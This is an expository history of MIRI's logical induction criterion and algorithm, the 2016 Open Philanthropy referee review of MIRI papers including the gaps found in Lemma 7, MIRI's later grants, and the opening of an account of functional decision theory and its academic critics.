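The open forum had produced a public record of the problem, but the solution came from Garrabrant, who had done the most to formulate it. He found it while trying to satisfy both aims at once. He treated probabilities as market prices, so either kind of mistake let a trader make money. If "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and pay out only $1. If the market underprices a digit of π, a trader can buy it.

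### The logical induction criterion

The definition has four ingredients:

- A **deductive process** publishes a growing list of proved sentences. Dₙ is the list on day n, such as all theorems of Peano Arithmetic that have proofs of at most n characters.
- A **market** is a computable sequence of prices. Pₙ(φ), a number between 0 and 1, is the price on day n, in dollars, of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. It is also the reasoner's probability for φ on that day.
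- A **trader** is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, that turn the prices so far into orders to buy or sell shares. The size of each order must vary continuously with the prices.
- A trader is **efficiently computable** if a program can write its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².

It remains to say when a trader beats the market. Many of its shares may concern sentences that nobody has settled, so the definition considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with Dₙ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling W gives the trader's cash and shares a value. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, the possible values are

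{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W agrees with Dₙ }

The trader **exploits** the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

The lower bound excludes traders that risk unlimited losses. Suppose a trader spends 50 cents every day on a sentence that will never be settled. Its gains have no limit if the sentence is labelled true, but its losses have no limit if the sentence is labelled false, so it does not exploit the market.

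A trader can profit even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Until the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the trader could lose all $5. After that, every remaining labelling makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead.

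### A bet on distant digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61 but the fourth is far too long to write out. The example needs such remote positions because a program can calculate the nth digit of π in polynomial time. If φₙ were about the nth digit, an efficient trader could buy the sentences that are true, and the market would have to learn the digits themselves.

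Suppose the market keeps offering φₙ at 0.05 on day n. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then buys a share of that day's φₙ. If 7s turn up a tenth of the time, 1,000 settled bets cost $50 and pay about $100.

| Price of "this digit is a 7" | Trade | Approximate gain over 1,000 settled bets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Buy | $100 − $50 = $50 |
| $0.09 | Buy | $100 − $90 = $10 |
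| $0.10 | Either | $0 |
| $0.15 | Sell | $150 − $100 = $50 |

The trader never has more than 5 cents at stake on unsettled digits. It may lose money at first through bad luck, but as the proportion of 7s approaches one tenth, its profit grows by about 5 cents per bet. It exploits the market because its possible losses are limited while its gains grow without limit. If it bought a share every day without waiting for earlier bets to settle, it could be $50 down after 1,000 unsettled bets, and its possible losses would keep growing.

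At a price of 0.09, the trader still profits, but more slowly. If the price differs from 0.10 by at least some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader can exploit the market by buying when the price is too low or selling when it is too high. In a logical inductor, the price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 0.10.

This argument assumes that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these digits of π in which 7s are unusually common or unusually rare. Nobody has proved this. If the digits did contain a pattern that an efficient trader could use, the market's prices would have to come to reflect it.

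### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Each day, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It takes the next few traders from a list of all efficiently computable ones and adds them to those it already simulates.
2. It scales down any trade that could push a trader's losses past a fixed budget.
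3. It combines the scaled-down traders into one large trader, with weights that keep the total budget finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large one could too.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain that day.

The last step looks circular because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", and a trader that buys one share of it if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. This trader buys or sells at every price, so no price can balance its orders. But if a trader's orders change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there must be a price at which it does neither. To follow this continuity rule, the trader betting on π might buy a full share at 0.08 or less, half a share at 0.085 and nothing at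 0.09 or more.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to all the relevant sentences at once. It guarantees prices at which, for each sentence, the large trader either makes no trade, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm only has to approximate these prices closely enough that the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to $1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). None of the traders inside the large trader can exploit the market either.

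### What follows from the criterion

The paper lists 17 properties that various writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its authors designed the criterion to satisfy only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would profit if the property failed.

| Property | What must happen | How a trader would profit otherwise |
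|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence settles down | Buy whenever it falls to 0.40 and sell whenever it returns to 0.60 |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices obey the rules of probability, and theorems reach 1 | Buy a proved theorem every day at 0.98 |
| Recognising theorems | If a program can quickly list theorems φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 | Buy φₙ when it is cheap, wait for the proof, and repeat |
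| Exclusive alternatives | If exactly one sentence in each group is provably true, the group's prices approach a total of 1 | Sell one share of each for $1.20 and pay out $1 |

The result about recognising theorems lets the market give theorems high probabilities before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. For any particular input n, one can prove it by running the program. The statement about input n is quick to write down, so for large enough n, a logical inductor gives it a probability near 1 by day n, however long the program would take to finish. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

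A logical inductor may become certain of a sentence without justification on a particular day, but if its axioms leave the sentence open, the price always settles strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for less than $1. The axioms cannot refute the sentence, so some labelling always makes every share worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. In a stronger version of this result, the inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms of Peano Arithmetic holding at once, which Demski's prior could not do.

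The same limit applies to the sentence "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", which Peano Arithmetic cannot settle. In a logical inductor based on Peano Arithmetic, the sentence's price therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns from experience to expect by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols.

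Logical inductors can also assign probabilities to statements about their own prices. For sentences of the form "on day n, this sentence has a probability below 0.80", the price on day n approaches 0.80. It gets so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. Christiano's reflection schema gave similar answers but no way to compute them. The new algorithm can compute its answers, but they are accurate only in the long run.

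The result closest to the Löbian obstacle is about self-trust. The authors summarise it loosely as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here E_now is the inductor's current expectation, and ≳ means that any shortfall disappears in the long run. Conditional on its later probability for φ being above 95 percent, the inductor already gives φ a probability of about 95 percent or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, because self-reference creates exceptions. For example, let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". Conditional on that probability being at least 0.5, φ is false, so the inductor rightly gives it almost no probability. Logical inductors thus have a probabilistic substitute for the guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out for proof-based agents. But they do not choose actions, so this substitute does not by itself produce an agent that can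 approve its successor.

### Where the guarantees stop

These guarantees concern the long run, and the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and changed nothing else, the market would still be a logical inductor. The argument about π also doesn't show that the price will become reasonable within a useful time, because the trader has to wait extremely long for one remote digit to be settled before it bets on the next.

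Computing the prices is also far too slow to use, since the algorithm simulates more and more traders and searches for prices that defeat them all. *Logical Induction* calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares had answered a similar complaint about *Inductive Coherence* by pointing out that existing ideal methods of induction could not be computed at all, so even an extremely slow algorithm was progress.

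Calibration has limits too. In the example with blocks of sentences, the right probability is always 50 percent, yet the record looks badly calibrated after almost every block. The paper guarantees good calibration only if the proportion of true sentences converges or the answers arrive quickly enough. Critch's seminar slides from that autumn, *Logical Induction* (2016), present the second condition as a question still under active research.

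Three of the 17 properties definitely fail. One is certainty about every true universal generalisation, which Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out. The others are efficiency and the ability to direct effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. The authors were unsure about two more, including whether logical inductors give sensible answers about impossible situations. Such answers matter for updateless decision theory, because Dai's "mathematical intuition" had to provide them as well as assign probabilities to logical statements.

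### Checking and releasing the result

MIRI released the paper on 12 September 2016, less than five months after Soares had posed the problem in public. In the meantime, it asked Open Philanthropy, which was reviewing its research, to keep the result confidential. Two years later, MIRI quoted Anna Salamon, a board member, in a post as saying that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it.

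Salamon was describing, without praising or condemning the check, how strange MIRI would look to her without the idea of deconfusion, the institute's word for research whose product is clearer concepts. She noted that the result involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory. She did not say what the check involved or what would have counted as a danger, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was worth doing. The check does show that MIRI treated publishing pure theory as a possible risk two years before it announced a non-disclosure policy.

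After the paper came out, Soares wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2016) that a work that large undoubtedly still contained bugs, and he gave an email address for corrections. The full paper ran to more than 120 pages, so MIRI also posted an abridged version. Critch presented the work that year at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement.

### Mathematicians and philosophers respond

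A week after the release, Yuan explained the paper on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. The first commenter complained that the post stopped "just before the fun bit", which was how the algorithm works. Within a day, another reader, Oscar Cunningham, clearly explained the combined trader and the fixed-point theorem.

The most searching criticism came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics. He pointed to a limitation stated in the paper, that a logical inductor cannot concentrate on a chosen question. Corfield thought one of the most interesting things about mathematical belief was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a particular conjecture.

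In Corfield's example, someone works out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 percent sure it is right. A friend points out that if the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. If there was also a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway, confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. The person already knew the area of a ring and has learned only that the formula agrees with it. Corfield thought that analogies guide many such judgements, and he wanted any reasonably complete theory of mathematical belief to include them.

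Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that logical inductors do detect a certain kind of analogy. Suppose a program can quickly list two series of hard statements, and the nth statements in each are usually both true or both false. The inductor's prices for one series will then come to reflect its prices for the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies pair statements so neatly. Yuan thought that how people use analogy was more a question for cognitive science, whereas the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

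Yuan's distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer all of Corfield's objection. The theorems describe what happens eventually over an infinite sequence of statements. A mathematician usually wants to know how much to believe one conjecture now, but the criterion permits any answer.

Others in the thread pointed to related fields. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a Bayesian version of complexity theory, which did not yet have much rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which takes into account the effort that thinking takes. Soares replied with a list of open questions and relevant papers, and asked Baez which directions he wanted to see pursued. Nobody in the thread reported an error in the paper.

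### Refereed publication and later work

A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), appeared at TARK, a conference on theoretical aspects of rationality and knowledge. It presented the criterion and its main consequences to specialists in logic, game theory and philosophy. This gave academics a peer-reviewed statement of the theory, but the paper had no room for full proofs and referred readers to the longer 2016 preprint, which MIRI had posted itself.

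Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer turned from belief to choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, presented at TARK in 2023. A decision-maker sees the reward only for the option it takes, so it cannot learn about the others just by watching. In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each efficiently computable hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than the agent itself expects, but it may reject those whose recommendations repeatedly earn less than predicted.

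Suppose such an agent must repeatedly choose between 8 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. If the digits are unpredictable to it, it learns to value the ticket at about 10 cents and to take it. The theory also applies to games in which other players predict the agent. A range of outcomes can provably be stable among such agents, including mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The theory fills a gap that the 2016 paper had acknowledged, but it too guarantees good results only in the long run.

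*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski wrote with Garrabrant, calls logical induction an "early attempt" to extend Solomonoff's approach to mathematical uncertainty. In 2017, Vanessa Kosoy had also adapted the idea of competing bettors for forecasters whose models describe only part of the world.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) continue research on the underlying difficulty in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They examine two natural demands on a logic of induction: that its language can express arithmetic, and that its probabilities are computable. They show that various natural proposals lead to probabilities that arithmetic cannot define. The most natural way of weakening the assumptions makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable. The final prices of a logical inductor are also definable but not computable. A program can calculate the prices for any given day,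 but no program can calculate the limits they approach.

By 2026 logical induction had also become part of the standard introduction to the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, moves from FairBot's yes-or-no proof search to logical uncertainty and presents logical induction as one way to handle it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction alongside the original work on reflective oracles.

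## The 2016 outside review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Its staff found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess, because the work did not always belong to an academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to judge it, so they asked computer scientists to referee some of it. Unlike forum readers, who had always chosen what to read and how closely, the referees had to go through whole papers and answer set questions about novelty, soundness and difficulty. Their reports are therefore a useful test of what outside readers add.

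### How the review worked

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. As Open Philanthropy explained in its account of the grant, it had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, to help it judge what further hires might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, by then one of its own technical advisers. The five were:

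- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy
- *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities that respect logical relations
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on forecasting when answers arrive very late
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and presented in person

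Four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four papers, with two advisers reading each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external referees. Each paper had two external reports except the one on theorem provers, which had one because qualified readers were scarce. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for risks from advanced AI, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

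Before the papers went out for review, Open Philanthropy asked Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict the reviewers' verdicts. Soares later published his answers, which he had warned were rough.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What the referees thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strongly favourable (one external report) |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
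| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Competent, but of doubtful interest |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little added to existing knowledge, and proofs not rigorous enough |

He was roughly right about the two papers on logical uncertainty and too pessimistic about the theorem prover. He also thought a paper applying reflective oracles to agents that learn about one another had at least a 40 percent chance of a good verdict, but Open Philanthropy did not review it.

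### What the referees made of the work

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It judged the total output it reviewed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be considerably more productive. This estimate covered a handful of selected results, not everything MIRI's staff had done in the period.

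The theorem-prover paper was the main exception. HOL is a formal logic that people use to check proofs by computer. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted it to support a program that replaces itself n times, installing each new version only after checking it. Their method assumes that n extremely large sets exist, each nested inside the next. If a copy of HOL inside HOL can prove a statement using n of these sets, the statement is true provided that n + 1 of them exist. Each round therefore uses up one of the assumptions. They applied the method to parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's earlier proposal for getting around the Löbian obstacle.

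The external referee, whose report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), knew of no earlier system that could support a tower of such reasoning of any chosen height in a general-purpose logic. They estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, though one of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. They also noted that the authors had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed and reported that Kumar was leading the follow-up work, which was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

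*Inductive Coherence* received less favorable reviews. One referee saw no reason to prefer the paper's chosen conditions to others and pointed out that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential (2^(2ⁿ), for example, exceeds 10³⁰⁰ when n is 10). Worse, someone who had to act on an early estimate would not know how far it was from the final one, and the referee suspected that no program could work this out in general. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers similarly worried that the method could treat an unproved statement as certain today, as long as it corrected this later.

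Both objections identified a real limit. Logical induction, whose guarantees are long-run, did not remove it. The referees found this limit without any special knowledge of agent foundations.

The other external referee wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones failed. Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one, the new method's ability to accept all the axioms of Peano Arithmetic at once. This modest improvement was useful because it let outsiders see what the paper's abstract conditions were for.

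### The gaps in Lemma 7

The referees' most concrete discovery was in *Asymptotic Convergence*. The paper relies on Lemma 7 to show that its algorithm, which compares forecasters on widely spaced predictions, eventually follows the best one. The lemma states, roughly, that no forecaster can build up an unlimited advantage over one that makes the best possible use of the available information.

The proof treats each comparison as a bet that does not favour the rival on average. A long run of luck could still put the rival ahead, but a large lead is very unlikely. A standard kind of inequality shows that, for any number M fixed in advance, the probability of a lead of at least M is at most e^(−bM), where b is a positive constant.

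One referee found that the authors had not justified using this inequality. There were three gaps:

- **Information about the future.** The proof keeps a record of what was known before each bet. The authors had defined the records using the total number of comparisons, which depends on later outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Before the third toss, the chance of heads on that toss is one half. But anyone who knows that there will be a fourth toss also knows that the third will land tails. If the records contained similar clues, the bets might no longer be fair.
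- **A number that was not fixed.** The authors replaced M with a quantity that depended on how many comparisons had taken place so far, which is itself a matter of chance. To show why this is invalid, the referee let M be whatever lead the rival actually obtains. The lead is then certain to be at least M, although the inequality would give a probability below 1.
- **An unproved assumption.** The authors asserted that their records formed a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next step depends only on the present state. They gave no argument for this.

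To fix the second gap, the referee suggested applying the inequality separately for each possible number of comparisons, then adding up the resulting probabilities. This works because the algorithm requires a slightly larger lead after each additional comparison, so the probabilities shrink by a constant factor. If each were half the one before, they would add up to no more than twice the first. The next lemma, on inferior forecasters, relied on the same reasoning and had the same problems.

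The referee wrote that the validity of the results "cannot be established" from the proofs as they stood, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, then published a clarification. Soares admitted that the proof had been "a bit lax" and said the clarification confirmed that the records depend only on observations available at the relevant time, so they contain no clues about the future, and that they do form a Markov chain. MIRI added the clarifications to the online paper.

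The theorem therefore survived, though the referee had found missing justifications in its proof. Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect, and nobody went quite that far. Still, the original paper gave readers no adequate reason to believe its main theorem. Of the three people whose reports on the paper are public, only one located the problem. The second external referee complained of "hand-waving" but did not identify the faulty steps in Lemma 7, and the adviser found the technical quality reasonable. The referee who found the problem knew the standard tools for sequences of random events and suggested some that might make the Markov chain unnecessary. Any trained mathematician could in principle have found the gaps, but experience with such proofs helped.

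That referee also listed related work that the paper had missed and corrected its description of an earlier result, which did not require bounded delays. The other external referee believed that nobody else had considered unbounded delays, so one outside expert might not have been enough here either.

### Where MIRI thought the referees had misread the problem

The referee who found the gaps also asked why the authors had not used the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that this method fails on the paper's own example, which has ever longer blocks of true or false statements. The method still fails if older results count for less. This was a good answer, but the referee had reason to want the authors to discuss the method explicitly.

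The referee also asked what the algorithm was supposed to predict. If it faced only one type of computation, the referee argued, delays should not matter in the long run because enough answers would eventually arrive, while with several types it would need some information to tell them apart. Soares was not sure he understood the objection, but thought it missed the intended setting. MIRI imagined a list of all possible programs running side by side. The algorithm receives each result as it occurs, for example that program 37 has just halted with output 1, and has to learn which later results are predictable. It is given each program's number, which it can use to tell the cases apart.

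Soares had expected such misunderstandings. He predicted that readers would complain that the paper didn't use obvious simplifications from online learning, the study of forecasters that learn as answers come in. Most of those simplifications, he wrote, would break the connection with the problem MIRI cared about. He conceded that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, since the authors "aren't natives to this subfield". MIRI shared responsibility for the confusion, because the paper's title presented it as a contribution to online learning and the referees judged it as one.

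The second external referee raised a doubt about the paper's definitions that was harder to attribute to misreading. Researchers usually measure a forecaster's regret, meaning how much worse it has done than its best rival. The paper argues that the example with blocks makes this measure useless, but the referee replied that regret should be averaged over everything that might have happened. Suppose that the penalty for each forecast is the square of its error, and that each block has an even chance of being true. Answering "50 percent" always brings a penalty of 0.25. Answering "true" brings a penalty of 0 in a true block and 1 in a false one, for an average of 0.5. The forecaster that answers "50 percent" may be far behind after a particular true block, but its expected penalty is lower. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of this referee's report, but he did not discuss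 this point separately.

The referees also disagreed about difficulty. This referee thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The referee who had found the gaps thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument. The estimates differ partly because sketching a proof is easier than completing one, but they still show how uncertain Open Philanthropy's comparison with a graduate student is.

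### Disagreement about relevance

Open Philanthropy left the question of relevance mainly to its advisers and Dewey. The advisers generally did not believe solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

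One adviser expected real systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it was convenient, so obstacles to formal proof would matter little. If they did matter, the adviser suggested, a designer could add enough axioms for any finite number of successors, or let the system change only some of its parts. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either. MIRI had tried letting a system change only some of its parts, and it had not helped. Adding axioms for a finite chain of successors would remove the obstacle, but MIRI was studying it to learn what was missing from existing theories of reasoning.

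An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* preferred research on the faults of working systems. For example, Q-learning, a common way of training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers had recently corrected this with double Q-learning. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it anyway. MIRI hoped to find "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", problems that might be fairly easy but did not suit established methods.

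Soares attributed much of the dispute to two broader judgements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Neither judgement could be settled by a correct proof or by an expert in online learning, who is trained to assess whether a theorem is true, new and difficult.

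Yudkowsky also warned against judging the work by its difficulty. In comments written before the review, he argued that the ideas that eventually made AI safe would probably have simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have found themselves. His argument has some merit, since a clear definition can be valuable even if the theorems about it are easy, but bad ideas can be simple too. If MIRI expected experts to be unimpressed whether or not it was making progress, Open Philanthropy could learn little from their lack of enthusiasm, and MIRI needed to offer other evidence.

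### Logical induction and the effect of confidentiality

MIRI's best evidence was logical induction, but no external referee saw it. There was no paper to send them, and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano heard the presentation and wrote reviews, which are not among those Open Philanthropy published.

MIRI had announced *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* in April as "perhaps our most significant results from the past year", chiefly because their simple methods did not fit together. Soares counted them as a single result and thought a strong computer scientist might be excited by the pair but not by either alone. The external referees reported on them separately, but the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed from MIRI's announcement that the institute was having trouble reconciling two ideas of good reasoning,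 and thought this might be more interesting than the paper.

The second referee of *Asymptotic Convergence* did not believe that its methods and results would lead to significant future work. Open Philanthropy's list of material for review, drawn up before the papers went out, already included logical induction as a "secret result". When MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, it said that the two criticised papers had led directly to this more significant result. If so, the referee's forecast was already wrong when they made it, but they had not been told about logical induction because it was confidential.

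Even without the restriction, referees could not have done a normal review. They could have attended a talk, but they could not have checked more than 100 pages of unfinished proofs. The delay was short, and MIRI released the paper six days after announcing the grant. But those few weeks mattered to a funder making its decision that summer. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI considered the result more impressive than its earlier work, but remained substantially uncertain until it could review a finished paper.

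### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After the review it gave $500,000 for one year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) dates the award to August. Open Philanthropy meant the grant partly to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right goals, and to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review. It also thought its own assessment might be mistaken, and it saw value in supporting an unusual approach.

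MIRI described the reports as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It was more confident than the referees that the papers were steps in the right direction, but acknowledged that poor exposition might have kept them from seeing this.

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years. Instead it increased its support in 2017 to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the previous rate and about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy said the decision was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

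The new review suggests that the reviewers' expertise being in a neighbouring field was not the whole problem in 2016, since an outsider could recognise good work when given a complete paper with a stronger result. One favourable report is limited evidence, however, particularly as Open Philanthropy had previously been unable to find anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable because it was so different from other work on AI safety.

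Some supporters thought that difference was reason enough to fund it. In the discussion *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted the argument that MIRI was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That argument can justify a grant even if nobody has decided whether the assumptions are right. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, this time through a committee (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). The dispute about relevance continued after all three grants. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described this line of research as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to making advanced AI safe.

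## Functional decision theory and its academic critics

Computer scientists assessed MIRI's theorems in the 2016 review. A year later, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented a version of MIRI's decision theory written for philosophers. The central idea of functional decision theory (FDT), which it shares with timeless and updateless decision theory, is that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Two philosophers published detailed criticisms of FDT, and a related paper by Soares and an academic co-author appeared in a leading journal.

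### Intervening on a function

Causal decision theory asks what would happen if the agent acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares express this with a graph G, which shows what influences what, and an operation called "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To carry out do(Act = a), the agent sets its act to a in its model of the world, recalculates everything downstream of the act and leaves the rest alone. Each theory selects the a with the highest expected value:

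CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities and x is what it has observed. In the second formula, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its decision procedure on those inputs.

Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence", because both displays depend on the same function. If a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the same relation holds between the prediction and the act. So when an FDT agent imagines its function returning a different output, it also imagines a different prediction. The agent ignores mere correlations. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, an FDT agent who enjoys smoking will smoke, because the lesion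 does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. A causal agent updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to determine which output to vary, much as Dai's algorithm did.

FDT needs a graph that shows what depends on the function's output, and it is unclear how an agent could construct one. A function that returns A on a certain input could not have returned B, any more than 6288 + 1048 could have equalled 7337, so an agent considering B must reason about a logical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for doing this, so they assumed that the graph is given as part of the decision problem. They described the lack of a method as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

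### One standard verdict and one disputed one

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, FDT and evidential decision theory assign an expected value of $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both.

The theories separate when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that they are full. Causal and evidential agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only the large one, because it compares two possible outputs of its function for the input "both boxes full":

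- **One box.** The predictor probably foresees this and fills the large box. If she errs, the agent finds it empty and takes both boxes for $1,000. The average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- **Two boxes.** The predictor probably leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If she errs, it gets $1,001,000. The average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

The agent sees a full box, yet FDT's calculation for taking both boxes mostly concerns an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller sincerely promises to pay $1,000 in the city. Once there, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but someone who would not pay would probably have died in the desert.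 The two problems have the same structure, and many people think the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly that FDT agents end up with more of what they want.

### Schwarz's referee report

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal he does not name. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he says that he recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz thought that it made a significant point and that further revision could probably have made it publishable. He blamed the rejection mainly on unclear and inaccurate presentation, and denied that it happened because the authors were outside academia. He does not normally publish his referee reports but made an exception here, and he separated his complaints about the paper from his reasons for thinking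 the theory wrong.

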